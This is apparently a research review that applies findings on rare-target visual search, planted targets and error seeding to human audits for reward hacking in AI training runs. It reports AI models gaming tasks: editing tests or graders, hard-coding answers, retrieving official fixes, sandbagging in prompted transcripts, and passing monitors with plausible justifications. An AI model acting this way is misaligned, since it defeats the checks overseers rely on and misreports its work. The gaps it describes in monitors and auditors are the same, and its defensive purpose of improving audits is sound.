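False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout, which Becker's group took as a sign that the students had become better at telling targets from non-targets. I don't think the data show this, because with so few false alarms, a slightly greater willingness to report targets would produce much the same results.

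In their fourth experiment, 81 people looked for either a T or an O, and only some of them got feedback on the planted displays. For the rest, a planted display looked exactly like an ordinary one. Planting raised the hit rate on ordinary displays from 69% to 74%, and the gain did not differ reliably between the two groups. Making targets more common therefore seems to be enough to improve detection.

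Feedback may still help people find targets that are planted less often. One of the two letters appeared in only a fifth of the planted displays, and people got better at finding it only if they received feedback. This evidence is weak, because the gain was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Becker's group recommend feedback anyway. People missed about 30% of the planted targets when nobody pointed them out, and a target that goes unnoticed can't change anyone's expectations. Likewise, a seeded hack that an auditor passes as clean wouldn't change the auditor's expectations.

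Other researchers have changed people's expectations without planting targets, by giving false feedback. Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays that contained none. People then missed fewer real targets and raised more false alarms. The experiment also awarded and deducted points, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) removed the points in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, of which 20 (4%) contained a cancer that the researchers had added digitally. After each block, some participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. Others read that they were missing about 16%, and a control group received no feedback.

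People who believed they were doing badly missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than the control group. Their criterion became looser, and d′ showed no significant change. Those who believed they were doing well performed much like the control group. In a second experiment, the researchers exaggerated both kinds of error, hoping that people would reduce both, but misses did not fall and false alarms rose.

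A team that seeds hacks can truthfully tell an auditor that she missed 8 of the 20, which would probably loosen her criterion in much the same way. The second experiment suggests that this benefit could disappear if the team also tells her about every false alarm she raises.

### Keeping people alert

The idea of planting targets to hold people's attention goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, when vigilance researchers proposed adding artificial signals to long, dull watches. Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiments on signal frequency in the 1960s suggest that this would mostly make people more willing to report signals.

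The evidence is mixed on whether extra signals stop people from getting worse over time. The radar operators who saw simulated signals among live air traffic showed no decline, but they may have had other reasons to stay attentive. Laboratory participants declined even when targets were frequent.

Airports routinely plant targets using a system called threat image projection, which many countries require. The software inserts the image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the officer spots it, a message immediately appears to show that it was planted. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airports use the system mainly to train and monitor officers, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

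The same article cites research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that hadn't. Officers also said that it made the work more engaging, and the researchers speculated that it kept them more alert. But airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways, and performance data on it are classified. Even if the gain is real, it could also come from officers seeing more threats, receiving feedback or knowing that their managers are counting their misses.

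Motivation can also improve detection without planted targets. When Kunar and colleagues stressed the medical importance of finding cancers, people missed fewer of them. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not those searching mammograms, possibly because looking for cancer is already motivating. Auditors who know how a missed hack can damage a training run may also gain little from a pledge.

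### Planted targets or a second reader

Seeding takes time that a team could instead spend having two auditors read each output. Weijia Chen and Piers Howe compared these two uses of time in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). They modelled their experiments on breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, which uses double reading much as the English programme does.

In the first experiment, people looked for a faint T on a noisy background. The T appeared on 4% of displays, and a similar-looking L appeared on another 4%. In the double-reading method, two people searched the same displays separately and a reviewer settled their disagreements. In the alternative, only one person searched each display, which left time for many planted displays, or "catch trials". Every catch trial contained a T and gave feedback, and together they raised the prevalence of Ts from 4% to 44%.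 Reviewers then checked the single reader's reports. The readers knew about the planted displays and their purpose, because radiologists using this method would have to know too.

Chen and Howe used a statistical method called bootstrapping to estimate the odds that each measure was higher with catch trials.

| | Faint letters | Simulated tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate was higher with catch trials | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
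| False-alarm rate was higher | 6 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
| d′ was higher | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Criterion was looser | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

The second experiment replaced the letters with fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours and were harder to tell from the background. The false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and the probability that d′ had improved was slightly below 50%. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

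Their result is less discouraging for seeding than it sounds, because a single reader with planted targets probably found more real targets than two readers without them. But planting didn't help people tell targets from the background. The experiments were also small, with seven pairs of readers in each. They changed the number of readers along with the number of targets, so they can't show what planted targets would add if the second reader stayed.

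Planting may also make each search slower. In the letter experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to declare a display empty with catch trials and 13.5 seconds under double reading. The tumour experiment found no such difference.

### Labelling cells with known answers mixed in

The closest match to an audit team is a group of people labelling data that includes some items with known answers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied labellers who looked for blast cells in images of white blood cells. Data-labelling companies often mix in items with known answers to check their workers, so the researchers could change the share of blast cells among these items without changing the real work.

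Epping and colleagues first re-analysed two earlier experiments with students, who learned before each block what share of the cells would be blasts. When 10% were blasts, the average student missed 51% of them. The researchers then took the majority answer of several students for each image. In most conditions the majority made fewer errors than a single student, but at 10% prevalence it missed more blasts, and its miss rate rose with the number of students.

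This happens whenever each person is more likely than not to miss a target. Suppose three auditors each catch 40% of hacks, independently of one another. The chance that at least two of them catch a given hack is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

and with a majority of seven auditors it falls to 29%. If the team instead investigates any output that at least one of three auditors reports, it catches 78%, although it also has to look into many more false alarms. Majority voting is therefore a poor way to combine audits when most auditors miss most hacks.

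In the main experiment, 290 people labelled cells on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small cash prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition. A third of the images each person saw had known answers. People got feedback only on these images, and only these counted towards the prizes. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the known images, depending on the contest. Some people answered yes or no, and others gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

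When half of the known images were blasts, people missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms, so their errors were split much more evenly between the two. Across all the images a person saw, the share of blasts rose only from 20% to 30%. The known images may have had a large influence because they were the only ones with feedback, as in the luggage bursts, but this experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the higher share of blasts.

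The rest of the study tested whether calculation could improve the labels afterwards. Epping and colleagues adjusted each probability p to a new value f(p) with the formula

ln(f(p)/(1 − f(p))) = α × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

where α stretches or compresses the probabilities and β shifts them all up or down. They used the known images to find the α and β that made the adjusted probabilities fit the true answers best. With invented values of 2 for both α and β, an answer of 35% becomes 68%, while an answer of 10% becomes 8%.

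They applied the formula to each person's answers, then to the average of nine people's answers. The table gives approximate results for the condition in which 20% of the known images were blasts.

| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes-or-no answers or probabilities | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, adjusted probabilities | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no answers | 28% | under 3% |
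| Nine people, average of individually adjusted probabilities | 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, with the average adjusted as well | 9% | 3% |

Adjusting one person's answers led to more misses, which Epping and colleagues describe as overcorrection. Signal detection theory suggests a different explanation. The midpoints of the ranges in the first row imply a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.4. At 20% prevalence, the criterion that minimizes total errors is about 0.9, which gives a miss rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, almost exactly what the adjustment produced. The adjustment appears to have corrected the probabilities properly, and the misses came from counting a cell as a blast only if its probability was above 50%. A team that thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms should investigate anything with a probability above about 5%.

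The average of nine people's answers needed its own adjustment because it understates their combined evidence. Suppose only 20% of cells are blasts, and nine people each put the chance that a particular cell is a blast at 35%. Each has seen some sign of a blast, and their nine answers together are much stronger evidence than one person's, but the average is still 35%. About three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. This second adjustment moved many of them above 50%, and the miss rate fell to 9%.

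Even without any adjustment, the average of nine probabilities missed far fewer blasts than the vote of nine yes-or-no answers. A vote treats someone who is 45% sure the same as someone who is 2% sure. This is another reason to have auditors report how suspicious they are instead of answering yes or no.

Epping and colleagues also trained image-recognition models on the labels, and the models largely reproduced the labellers' pattern of errors. Models trained on yes-or-no labels with a 28% miss rate missed 24% of blasts. A hack detector trained on auditors' verdicts would probably miss many of the hacks the auditors miss.

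I trust the direction of these results more than the exact figures. The researchers made non-blasts more common by showing the same images rotated, so a labeller who recognized a cell had a clue that it wasn't a blast. They also built their 100 sets of nine answers per image from the same labellers, so the published error bars don't show how much a new group might differ. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the platform. 20% is also a high prevalence for a hack audit, and averaging nine opinions on every transcript is impractical.

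### What seeding costs

Suppose a team wants to audit 2,000 outputs, of which 20 (1%) are hacks, and to plant enough hacks to raise the prevalence to 50%. The other 1,980 outputs are clean, so the team needs 1,980 hacks in total and has to plant 1,960. The auditors then read 3,960 outputs instead of 2,000, which takes about 163 extra hours at five minutes per output.

Making the seeds would also be difficult. The set by Deshpande and colleagues has 268 transcripts that contain hacks, and planting all of them would raise the prevalence to only about 13%.

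The table gives the number of seeds for smaller increases. The last two columns are calculated from the equal-variance model, not measured. They assume an auditor with a d′ of 2 who thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and who takes the prevalence she experiences as the true one.

| Prevalence after seeding | Seeded hacks | Extra reading | Hit rate on real hacks | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
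| 1% (no seeding) | 0 | 0% | 58% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 20 | 1% | 71% | 7% |
| 5% | 84 | 4% | 85% | 16% |
| 10% | 200 | 10% | 92% | 27% |
| 50% | 1,960 | 98% | 99% | 69% |

The first few seeds have the largest effect, because the best criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds. Twenty seeds raise the hit rate by 13 percentage points. Raising the share of targets to 50% would be wasteful even if seeding took no effort, because this auditor would then report more than two-thirds of the clean outputs. Real people shift their criterion much less than the ideal observer, so they would probably need more seeds for the same gain and would raise fewer false alarms.

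The auditor in the first row already uses the best criterion given the harm from misses and false alarms, so any seeding moves her away from it. Seeding helps if she is too reluctant to flag, which could happen if she hears about her false alarms but never about her misses. A team can also correct this with less work by asking auditors for probabilities and then setting the threshold for investigation.

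Having a second auditor read all 2,000 outputs would take about as much effort as adding 1,960 seeds. If the two auditors' errors were independent and the team investigated everything either one reported, the hit rate would rise from 58% to 82% and the false-alarm rate from 3.6% to 7%. A single auditor who loosened her criterion enough to reach an 82% hit rate would have a false-alarm rate of 14%. The second auditor is the better use of that effort because she adds information, whereas seeding mostly changes how the first auditor acts on the information she already has. In practice, two auditors' errors overlap, so the advantage would be smaller.

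### Hacks of a kind that nobody planted

The other limit on seeding is that it may help only with hacks that resemble the seeds. Wolfe's group tested this in 2007 by adding common decoy targets. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, when people were searching for any kind of tool, including a common tool improved their detection of a rare one. But when they were searching for both water bottles and guns, a water bottle on 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared on 1%. The evidence for a benefit within a category is not entirely firm, because *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* counts adding common targets among the attempts that failed.

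Becker's group ran a more direct test in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their second experiment, 160 people looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. The T and the O each appeared on 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 planted displays and varied how many contained each target letter. People improved more at finding a letter the more often it was planted. When all 50 contained the same letter, people improved most at finding that letter and did not improve at finding the other.

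Their third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 people, suggests why. Four-fifths of the planted displays contained the same target letter. For about the first 12 places they looked on displays without a target, people favored shapes that resembled that letter. The gain came from looking in the right place sooner, since people inspected no more shapes than before and were no better at recognizing a target once they had looked at it. Planted displays made people take longer to declare a display empty in the earlier experiments, but not in this one.

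An auditor who keeps finding seeded hacks with hard-coded answers may similarly learn to look first for suspicious tables of values. That would help her find more hard-coded answers, but it wouldn't lead her to the line where a model edits the grader. If her reading time is limited, it might even leave her less time to reach that line, although Becker's group found no significant loss for the letter they never planted.

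Seeds don't have to be exact copies of the real hacks. The luggage bursts worked even though their guns and knives were different from the ones in the ordinary bags. Becker's group think that planting a variety of weapons might help people find weapons in general, but nobody has shown this yet. It is also unclear which hacks would count as the same category. Special-casing a test input may look much the same in any programming language, but copying a fix from the version history and copying it from a website leave quite different traces in a transcript, even though both are ways of looking up the answer.

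A team could plant a wide mix of hacks and add each new type as soon as an auditor finds it. But it can't plant a type it hasn't seen, so an auditor has to find the first example of a new type when all the planted hacks look different from it.

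## Audits for reward hacking and what the evidence predicts for them

How many hacks an auditor misses should depend on how rare hacks are. Published rates of hacking range from under 1% to 100%, but researchers count different things, and none of the rates below comes from a leading developer's ordinary training run. Audit methods also tend to make hacks look more common to the auditor than they are overall. No audit has yet tested the predictions from experiments on rare targets and long sessions.

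### How often models hack

METR is a research organisation that tests AI models on long software and research tasks. *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts METR's count of hacks by OpenAI's model o3. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, o3 hacked in 8 of 1,087 runs. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, it hacked in 39 of 128. Both figures are minimums, because the reviewers read every run for only three RE-Bench tasks, where they had already found a hack.

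The hacks were concentrated in a few tasks. All eight on HCAST came from two tasks, on which o3 had 24 runs. All 39 on RE-Bench came from three tasks with 73 runs, and o3 hacked one of these tasks in all 21 attempts. About one in 136 HCAST runs contained a known hack, compared with one in three on the two affected tasks. A team that finds one hack should therefore read every other run of that task. The post suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, although the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

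Newer models still hack on tasks that encourage it. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own test report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports hacking rates on coding problems that a model can't solve honestly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding models, used an AI agent to examine transcripts from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects, and count the solutions where the model retrieved the official fix instead of working it out. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and counted every attempted shortcut, whether or not it worked.

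| Model and outputs counted | Share that hacked | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o3, all HCAST runs | 0.7% (8 of 1,087) | Kokotajlo |
| o3, all RE-Bench runs | 30% (39 of 128) | Kokotajlo |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt against hacking | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45.0%, or 37.5% with a prompt against hacking | *Reward Hacking* |
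| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, successful SWE-bench Pro solutions | 63% | Cursor |
| Qwen3-8B, transcripts in the test set | 20% (7,944 of 40,552) | Jiang and colleagues |

Much of the spread in hacking rates comes from the denominators. A model can pass an impossible problem only by hacking, so rates on such problems measure how readily it cheats when honest work can't succeed, not how often it cheats in a normal mix of tasks.

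The 63% figure for Opus 4.8 covers only successful solutions. The model solved 87.1% of the problems, so it retrieved the fix on about 55% of all problems. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. It could therefore probably have solved, without help, about three-quarters of the problems where it retrieved the fix.

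The rate an audit reports can depend heavily on how it defines a hack. In one part of the HackTrace training data, where the model could edit its own tests, 11,003 transcripts contained a shortcut. The solution passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones in only 294 of them. An audit that counts attempts would report a rate about 37 times as high as one that counts only successful exploits.

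Safeguards also make reward hacking rarer. When Jiang and colleagues used their automatic detector to penalize shortcuts in reinforcement learning, the share of cheats among passing solutions fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. Anyone auditing the penalized run would face the same prevalence paradox as people checking email that a good filter has already screened.

### How the rate climbs within a run

The rate of reward hacking can also change quickly during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on rewards from a model judge that scored answers against a written list of requirements. In each run, they added a known weakness to the reward, such as a bonus for self-praise or certain words. They also kept the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores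 diverged.

The model learned to exploit the weakness in six of eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the score gap and the share of high-scoring answers using the shortcut both passed set thresholds. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps.

In the first 60 steps, before any hacking began, the team measured how often each shortcut occurred in answers that did the task well and in answers that didn't. The more strongly a shortcut was linked to good answers, the earlier hacking with it began. The earliest hacks are therefore likely to appear in otherwise good answers, which is a problem for auditors.

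Moya and colleagues explain mathematically how hacking can feed itself. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of those that are hacks. Under a simplified, continuous version of training with a fixed verifier, the log odds of a hack, z = ln(q/(1 − q)), change at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × (L + qD)

L is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. D is never negative, and it increases with the difference between the changes that make hacks likelier and those that make correct responses likelier. When q is tiny, the second term has little effect and L determines whether hacks spread. As q grows, the second term also contributes to their spread. L and D can both change during training, so the growth may stop.

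Suppose the log odds that an accepted response is a hack rise by a steady 0.05 per training step. Hacks then take about 46 steps to go from 0.1% to 1% of accepted responses, another 48 to reach 10%, and 44 more to reach half. The second term would make the later stages faster. The reward can still rise during this time. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted responses rises from 5% to 30%, the reward goes up by a fifth, but correct responses fall from 47.5% to 42% of all responses.

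The next table shows, for each stage, the chance that an audit of 200 randomly chosen accepted outputs finds at least one hack. The last column is for the ideal auditor from the theory section, who has a d′ of 2, considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms, and knows the current hack rate.

| Hacks among accepted outputs | Auditor who misses nothing | Ideal auditor with d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 3% |
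| 1% | 87% | 69% |
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A real auditor doesn't know the current rate of hacks and will probably estimate it from earlier rounds. If the rate has reached 1% but she still uses the criterion that suited 0.1%, her chance of finding any hacks is 29%, compared with 69% if she had updated it. Audits are therefore weakest early in the spread of a hack, when there would be least to undo.

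Moya and colleagues also designed a correction that uses audit results to make hacks less likely and correct responses more likely. Their theory assumes that an audit reveals the true label of a response. If a human auditor passed a hack as clean, the correction would reinforce the hack.

### How people have looked for hacks

METR built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 transcripts, partly by searching its existing runs for reward hacking. Staff looked for impossibly high scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used a model to flag suspicious transcripts. A person reviewed each hack before it entered the set. The team also produced 1,505 of the transcripts by instructing models to misbehave, mostly to underperform on purpose.

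People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, and 1,676 (62%) contain a behaviour that the team wanted to label. The reviewed set is therefore heavily enriched, and METR warns that its label frequencies are not base rates. METR did not measure how many hacks the reviewers missed. The best clue is an estimate of what the search before the review missed. The other 8,229 transcripts are presumed benign, with an estimated label error of 6%, or about 490 transcripts. The search found at most 184 unprompted examples across all the labelled behaviours. Many of the 490 may be minor, and the estimate comes from a reviewed set that was not a random sample, but undiscovered unprompted misbehaviour could easily outnumber the unprompted cases in the set.

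The o3 post compares two ways of searching for hacks by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking for unusually high scores found three hacks, and asking a model to flag hacks found four. Two were found by both methods, making five in total. If the two methods miss hacks independently, the standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, but this is very rough with numbers this small. On the affected RE-Bench tasks, reading every run uncovered far more hacks than checking for high scores alone, because many attempted hacks had failed and earned no unusual score.

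Filtering of this kind makes hacks more common among the runs a human reviews. On MALT, the best model monitors caught 80% to 90% of the target behaviours while flagging 5% of clean transcripts. If a monitor did as well on the HCAST runs, it would flag about seven of the eight hacks along with 54 clean runs, raising the prevalence from 0.7% to about 11%. That should make the reviewer more willing to report a hack. But she never sees the runs the monitor doesn't flag, so she can't catch the hacks it misses.

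Some teams have a model judge read every session first, then have people spot-check its judgements, concentrating on cases it flagged as serious. This works well for finding the judge's false alarms, but it can't measure how many hacks both the judge and the human would miss. Hacks are also, again, more common in the flagged cases than in sessions overall.

The HackTrace audit comes closest to a blind test. One annotator, who was not an author, labelled 305 transcripts without seeing the existing labels, most of which came from a model judge. The annotator followed written guidelines and used a language model to help read the code, but made every final decision. The annotator's labels matched the existing ones on 97% of the transcripts. Jiang and colleagues drew a set number of transcripts from each category, so shortcuts were more common in the sample (165 of 305, or 54%) than in the full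 test set (20%), going by the existing labels. The audit was meant to check those labels, so it did not measure how often the annotator missed a shortcut.

Wang's team also ran a blinded audit in which five authors judged whether the shortcut was visible in answers from around the estimated start of hacking. The audit tested whether they agreed about known shortcuts at chosen moments, not whether they would notice an unknown one in a long run.

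*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces a tool of the same name for human review. The team built it after finding that model monitors often accepted a hack when the agent gave a sophisticated justification. The tool groups similar actions and shows a reviewer which groups are unusually common in one set of runs. The team used it to discover that agents on a coding benchmark called Commit0 could recover the answers from the project's version history. Because the reviewer starts with the oddest groups, the tool raises the share of hacks in what she sees without adding any to the data. The discoveries show that a person can find a new kind of hack this way, but not how many she would overlook. A hack that every model uses equally often might not stand out in a comparison between models.

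### Why 97% agreement is not a 3% miss rate

An auditor can score well on an enriched sample and still have a much higher miss rate in an ordinary audit. If the final HackTrace labels are all correct, the HackTrace annotator recognized 158 of 165 shortcuts, a miss rate of 4%, and wrongly reported 2 of 140 clean transcripts. Under the equal-variance model, this gives a d′ of about 3.9 and a criterion of 0.23.

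Suppose the same person audits transcripts of which 2% are hacks, and becomes stricter by 0.78, as the observers tested by Fleck and Mitroff did between 50% and 2% prevalence. The miss rate would rise from 4% to about 17%. Agreement would also rise, from 97% to 99.5%, because nearly all transcripts would be clean and easy to pass. A team that tracked only agreement would think its auditor had improved. This example is an illustration, and nobody has measured that shift on code.

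An audit's findings also depend on which transcripts it samples. A simple rule labelled 36,661 transcripts in the dataset clean because the model had failed the tests without editing them. The annotator read 30 of these and confirmed that all were clean. Even if those 30 had been chosen at random, by the rule of three, shortcuts could still be present in up to about 10% of such transcripts. An audit that draws a fixed number from each category puts most of its effort where labels are already plentiful, while missed hacks are more likely to be in the large category that it hardly samples.

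It is also unclear whether the seven unreported shortcuts were misses. In two, the model judge was wrong, because the program printed a constant that was correct for every input. The other five were edits to the test file that the annotator did not count as shortcuts. Each transcript had at most three turns of up to 600 tokens (short pieces of text), far less than most auditors have to read.

### Models that judge transcripts in groups

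TRACE (Testing Reward Anomalies in Code Environments), a benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, includes a test of whether comparing transcripts helps detect hacks. The team gave AI models transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten, and scored how well they separated hacks from clean transcripts. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single transcripts and 63% in groups. These scores are macro F1, which averages a model's results on hacks and on clean transcripts, so they are not the share of hacks caught. Claude Opus 4.5 was right every time it reported a hack in a single transcript, but it reported very few. It gained the most from groups of ten, about 34 points.

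The team also varied the share of clean transcripts in a group from 25% to 90%. Models named the type of hack more accurately when more of the group was clean. This measure covers only transcripts that the model had already detected as hacks, so the result doesn't show that models missed fewer hacks when hacks were rare, which would be the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. A model that sees a whole group at once can also compare transcripts with the clean ones, while a person who reads them one after another mainly learns to expect another clean one.

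These results concern models, and people may behave differently. Side-by-side review would be easy to try with human auditors, since training often produces several answers to the same prompt. Auditors would no longer have to judge each answer from memory, and one that passes in an unusual way might stand out. But if most of the answers share the same hack, the hack could look normal.

The models' mistakes may carry over to human auditors more readily than their scores. The models often passed a hack when the user in the transcript had accepted the result or when the agent had been open about its shortcut, and human auditors could do the same.

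### From the laboratory to the audit

Auditors seldom learn that they have missed a hack. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues suggests that rarity should therefore raise their miss rate less than it did in experiments that gave feedback, unless earlier audits have already convinced them that hacks are rare. Confidence in this prediction should be moderate at best, because there is also evidence for a rival prediction.

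Prevalence-induced concept change is the rival prediction. As hacks become rarer, auditors without feedback would broaden their idea of a hack and report more doubtful cases, as people did in some sorting tasks but not reliably in visual search. This broadening requires a concept with unclear boundaries, which reward hacking has. On one RE-Bench task, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly believed were available. The reviewers counted this as hacking, but in text reposted by Kokotajlo they doubted whether it was really cheating. In the HackTrace audit, seven of the nine disagreements were about whether an edit or a special case should count as a hack.

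Both predictions could hold, but for different hacks. An auditor might flag more and more harmless special cases while missing the one line that edits the grader. The reports that the team rejects would help show which is happening. As hacks become rarer, rejected reports of borderline code should decrease if auditors are flagging less readily and increase if their category of hacks is widening. The evidence can't yet settle which effect would be larger.

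TRACE covers 54 kinds of hack, and the auditor also has to recognize kinds that nobody has listed. A new trick should be easy to miss even in a run full of familiar ones. The airport game, the searches that mixed common and rare targets, and the planted-letter experiments all support this prediction, so its direction is among the safest here. The size of the effect is much less certain because those experiments used pictures and letters.

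However, an auditor who looks for anything strange, as a screening radiologist does, may stay more willing to report problems than one who works through a list of known hacks. Keyword searches miss hacks whose descriptions don't contain the expected words.

An auditor who expects to find nothing should be more likely to stop reading a long transcript before she reaches the hack, although the laboratory evidence on early quitting is mixed. Results from models suggest that length itself may also matter. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on six sets of examples. The hit rates of the four strongest models were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the long, multi-step transcripts from MALT and TRACE than on the other sets. The team cautions that these transcripts differed from the others in task and type of hack as well as length. They also left out transcripts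 of more than 32,000 tokens.

Long transcripts can also help an auditor, because the same hack may appear in the model's plan, its commands and its closing summary, while a laboratory display usually contains one target. The o3 post describes some hacks as easy to recognize because the model explained its strategy, and others as requiring knowledge of the task and careful reading of the code. Auditors are fairly likely to miss more hacks in long transcripts than in short ones when the model doesn't announce them. Whether rarity widens this gap is largely a guess.

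**Self-paced reading.** An auditor who sets her own pace should catch nearly the same share of reward hacks late in a session as early on, though she will probably read faster and flag fewer cases as the session continues. The best evidence is the English screening data. This prediction deserves moderate confidence because those readers were experts looking at images, and vigilance studies of judgements about symbols have had inconsistent results. It would be much less certain if the auditor had a daily quota.

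Self-pacing offers no such protection against rarity, because laboratory observers who chose when to stop searching stopped sooner when targets were rare.

When an audit calls for judgement rather than spotting, auditors who only read unfamiliar work will probably miss many hacks at any prevalence. People who checked AI drafts and marks missed more than half of the planted errors even when errors were common, so many of the auditors' misses should come from failing to understand what they have read. The study of malicious emails suggests that rarity makes this worse, but that evidence is thin, so how much worse is less certain.

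Clear rules and good tools could help auditors catch many more hacks. The HackTrace annotator had a d′ of about 3.9, compared with 1.1 for the experts who checked an AI's marks, perhaps because the HackTrace programs were short and the guidelines were written down. If each kept the same d′ at a 1% hack rate and treated a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, then with the ideal criterion the annotator would catch about 94% of hacks and the experts about 20%. The 94% is probably too high for long transcripts. But the difference between the two is larger than the change most of the experiments found when targets went from common to rare, so how well auditors can check suspicious code may matter more than how rare the hacks are.

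## Planted hacks as a measure of what auditors miss

An audit team can estimate how many hacks its auditors miss by planting some and counting how many of those the auditors find. Software testers have done the same with bugs since the 1970s. The hard part is making planted hacks as difficult to find as real ones. Evidence from software suggests that planted bugs are often easier to find, and if planted hacks are too, the audit will look better than it is.

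### The arithmetic

A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits the idea to the software engineer Harlan Mills and traces the method to wildlife biology. Biologists release marked fish into a lake and later net some fish. If a fifth of the marked fish turn up in the net, it has probably caught about a fifth of the unmarked ones too. Testers do this with deliberate bugs, a practice known as error seeding. For an audit, the formula is

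real hacks present ≈ real hacks found / (seeds found / seeds planted)

Suppose an auditor reads 2,000 outputs with 40 planted hacks mixed in, and finds 26 of the planted hacks and 9 real ones. Her hit rate on the planted hacks is 65%. If she finds real hacks at the same rate, there are 9 / 0.65, or about 14, real hacks (0.7% of the 2,000 outputs), and she probably missed about five.

Forty seeds give only a rough estimate of the hit rate. The 95% interval for 26 out of 40 runs from 50% to 78%, which on its own puts the number of real hacks between about 12 and 18. Chance also affects how many of the real hacks she found. The confidence limits in the 1977 report account for both sources of chance by treating seeds and real defects as a single pool. For this audit, they run from about 10 to 22 real hacks.

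With fewer seeds, a single one can change the answer a lot. In an example based on the report's figures, a program has 80 bugs of its own and 20 seeded ones, and a tester finds 25 bugs altogether. If five of the 25 are seeds, the estimate is exactly 80. If four are seeds it rises to 105, and if six are it falls to 63. The report also offers a corrected formula,

(s + 1)(t + 1)/(c + 1) − 1 − t

where t is the number of seeds planted, c the number found, and s the number of defects found including seeds. It gives 13.7 for the audit above. The correction matters more when auditors find very few seeds, and it still gives an answer when they find none.

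A team can also estimate how many hacks were missed without planting any, by having two auditors read the same outputs and measuring the overlap between their lists, as in the estimate from METR's two ways of searching for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hacks. But if some hacks are hard for everyone to find, both auditors will mostly find the easy ones, so the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. An advantage of planted hacks is that a team can make some of them hard on purpose.

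### Planted defects are often easier to find

If the seeds in the worked example were easier to find than the real hacks, and the auditor caught only 40% of the real ones, her nine finds would imply about 22 real hacks instead of 14. She could not detect this error from the audit alone.

Software researchers have tested whether seeded and real bugs are equally hard to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarizes an experiment on 17 Pascal programs written independently to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both the seeded errors and the programs' own errors ranged from easy to hard, which is encouraging for the method. But errors of the same type were not equally hard, so one planted hard-coded answer can't represent every hard-coded answer.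 A seeded error also occasionally corrected one of the program's own errors, which an audit team can avoid by planting whole outputs instead of altering real ones.

Later evidence is worse for seeding. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers, programs that look for crashes by feeding software unusual inputs, for more than 80 years of computing time. On 16 test programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers triggered 828 of 978 injected bugs (85%) but none of the 50 known real bugs. One likely reason is that the injected bugs were closer than the real ones to code that runs on most inputs. Fuzzers don't read code as people do, but an auditor who mostly reads the main part of a solution could also find most planted hacks and miss real ones.

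Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, made a closer comparison by asking 12 AI models to review hardware code. Each of 42 designs had two faulty versions, one with a real bug that a language model had made while trying to write the code and one with a single small change inserted by a program. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the inserted one in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that an inserted change is visible in one place, while a model's own bug is embedded in code that looks right. Reward hacks are also made by a model trying to produce something that passes.

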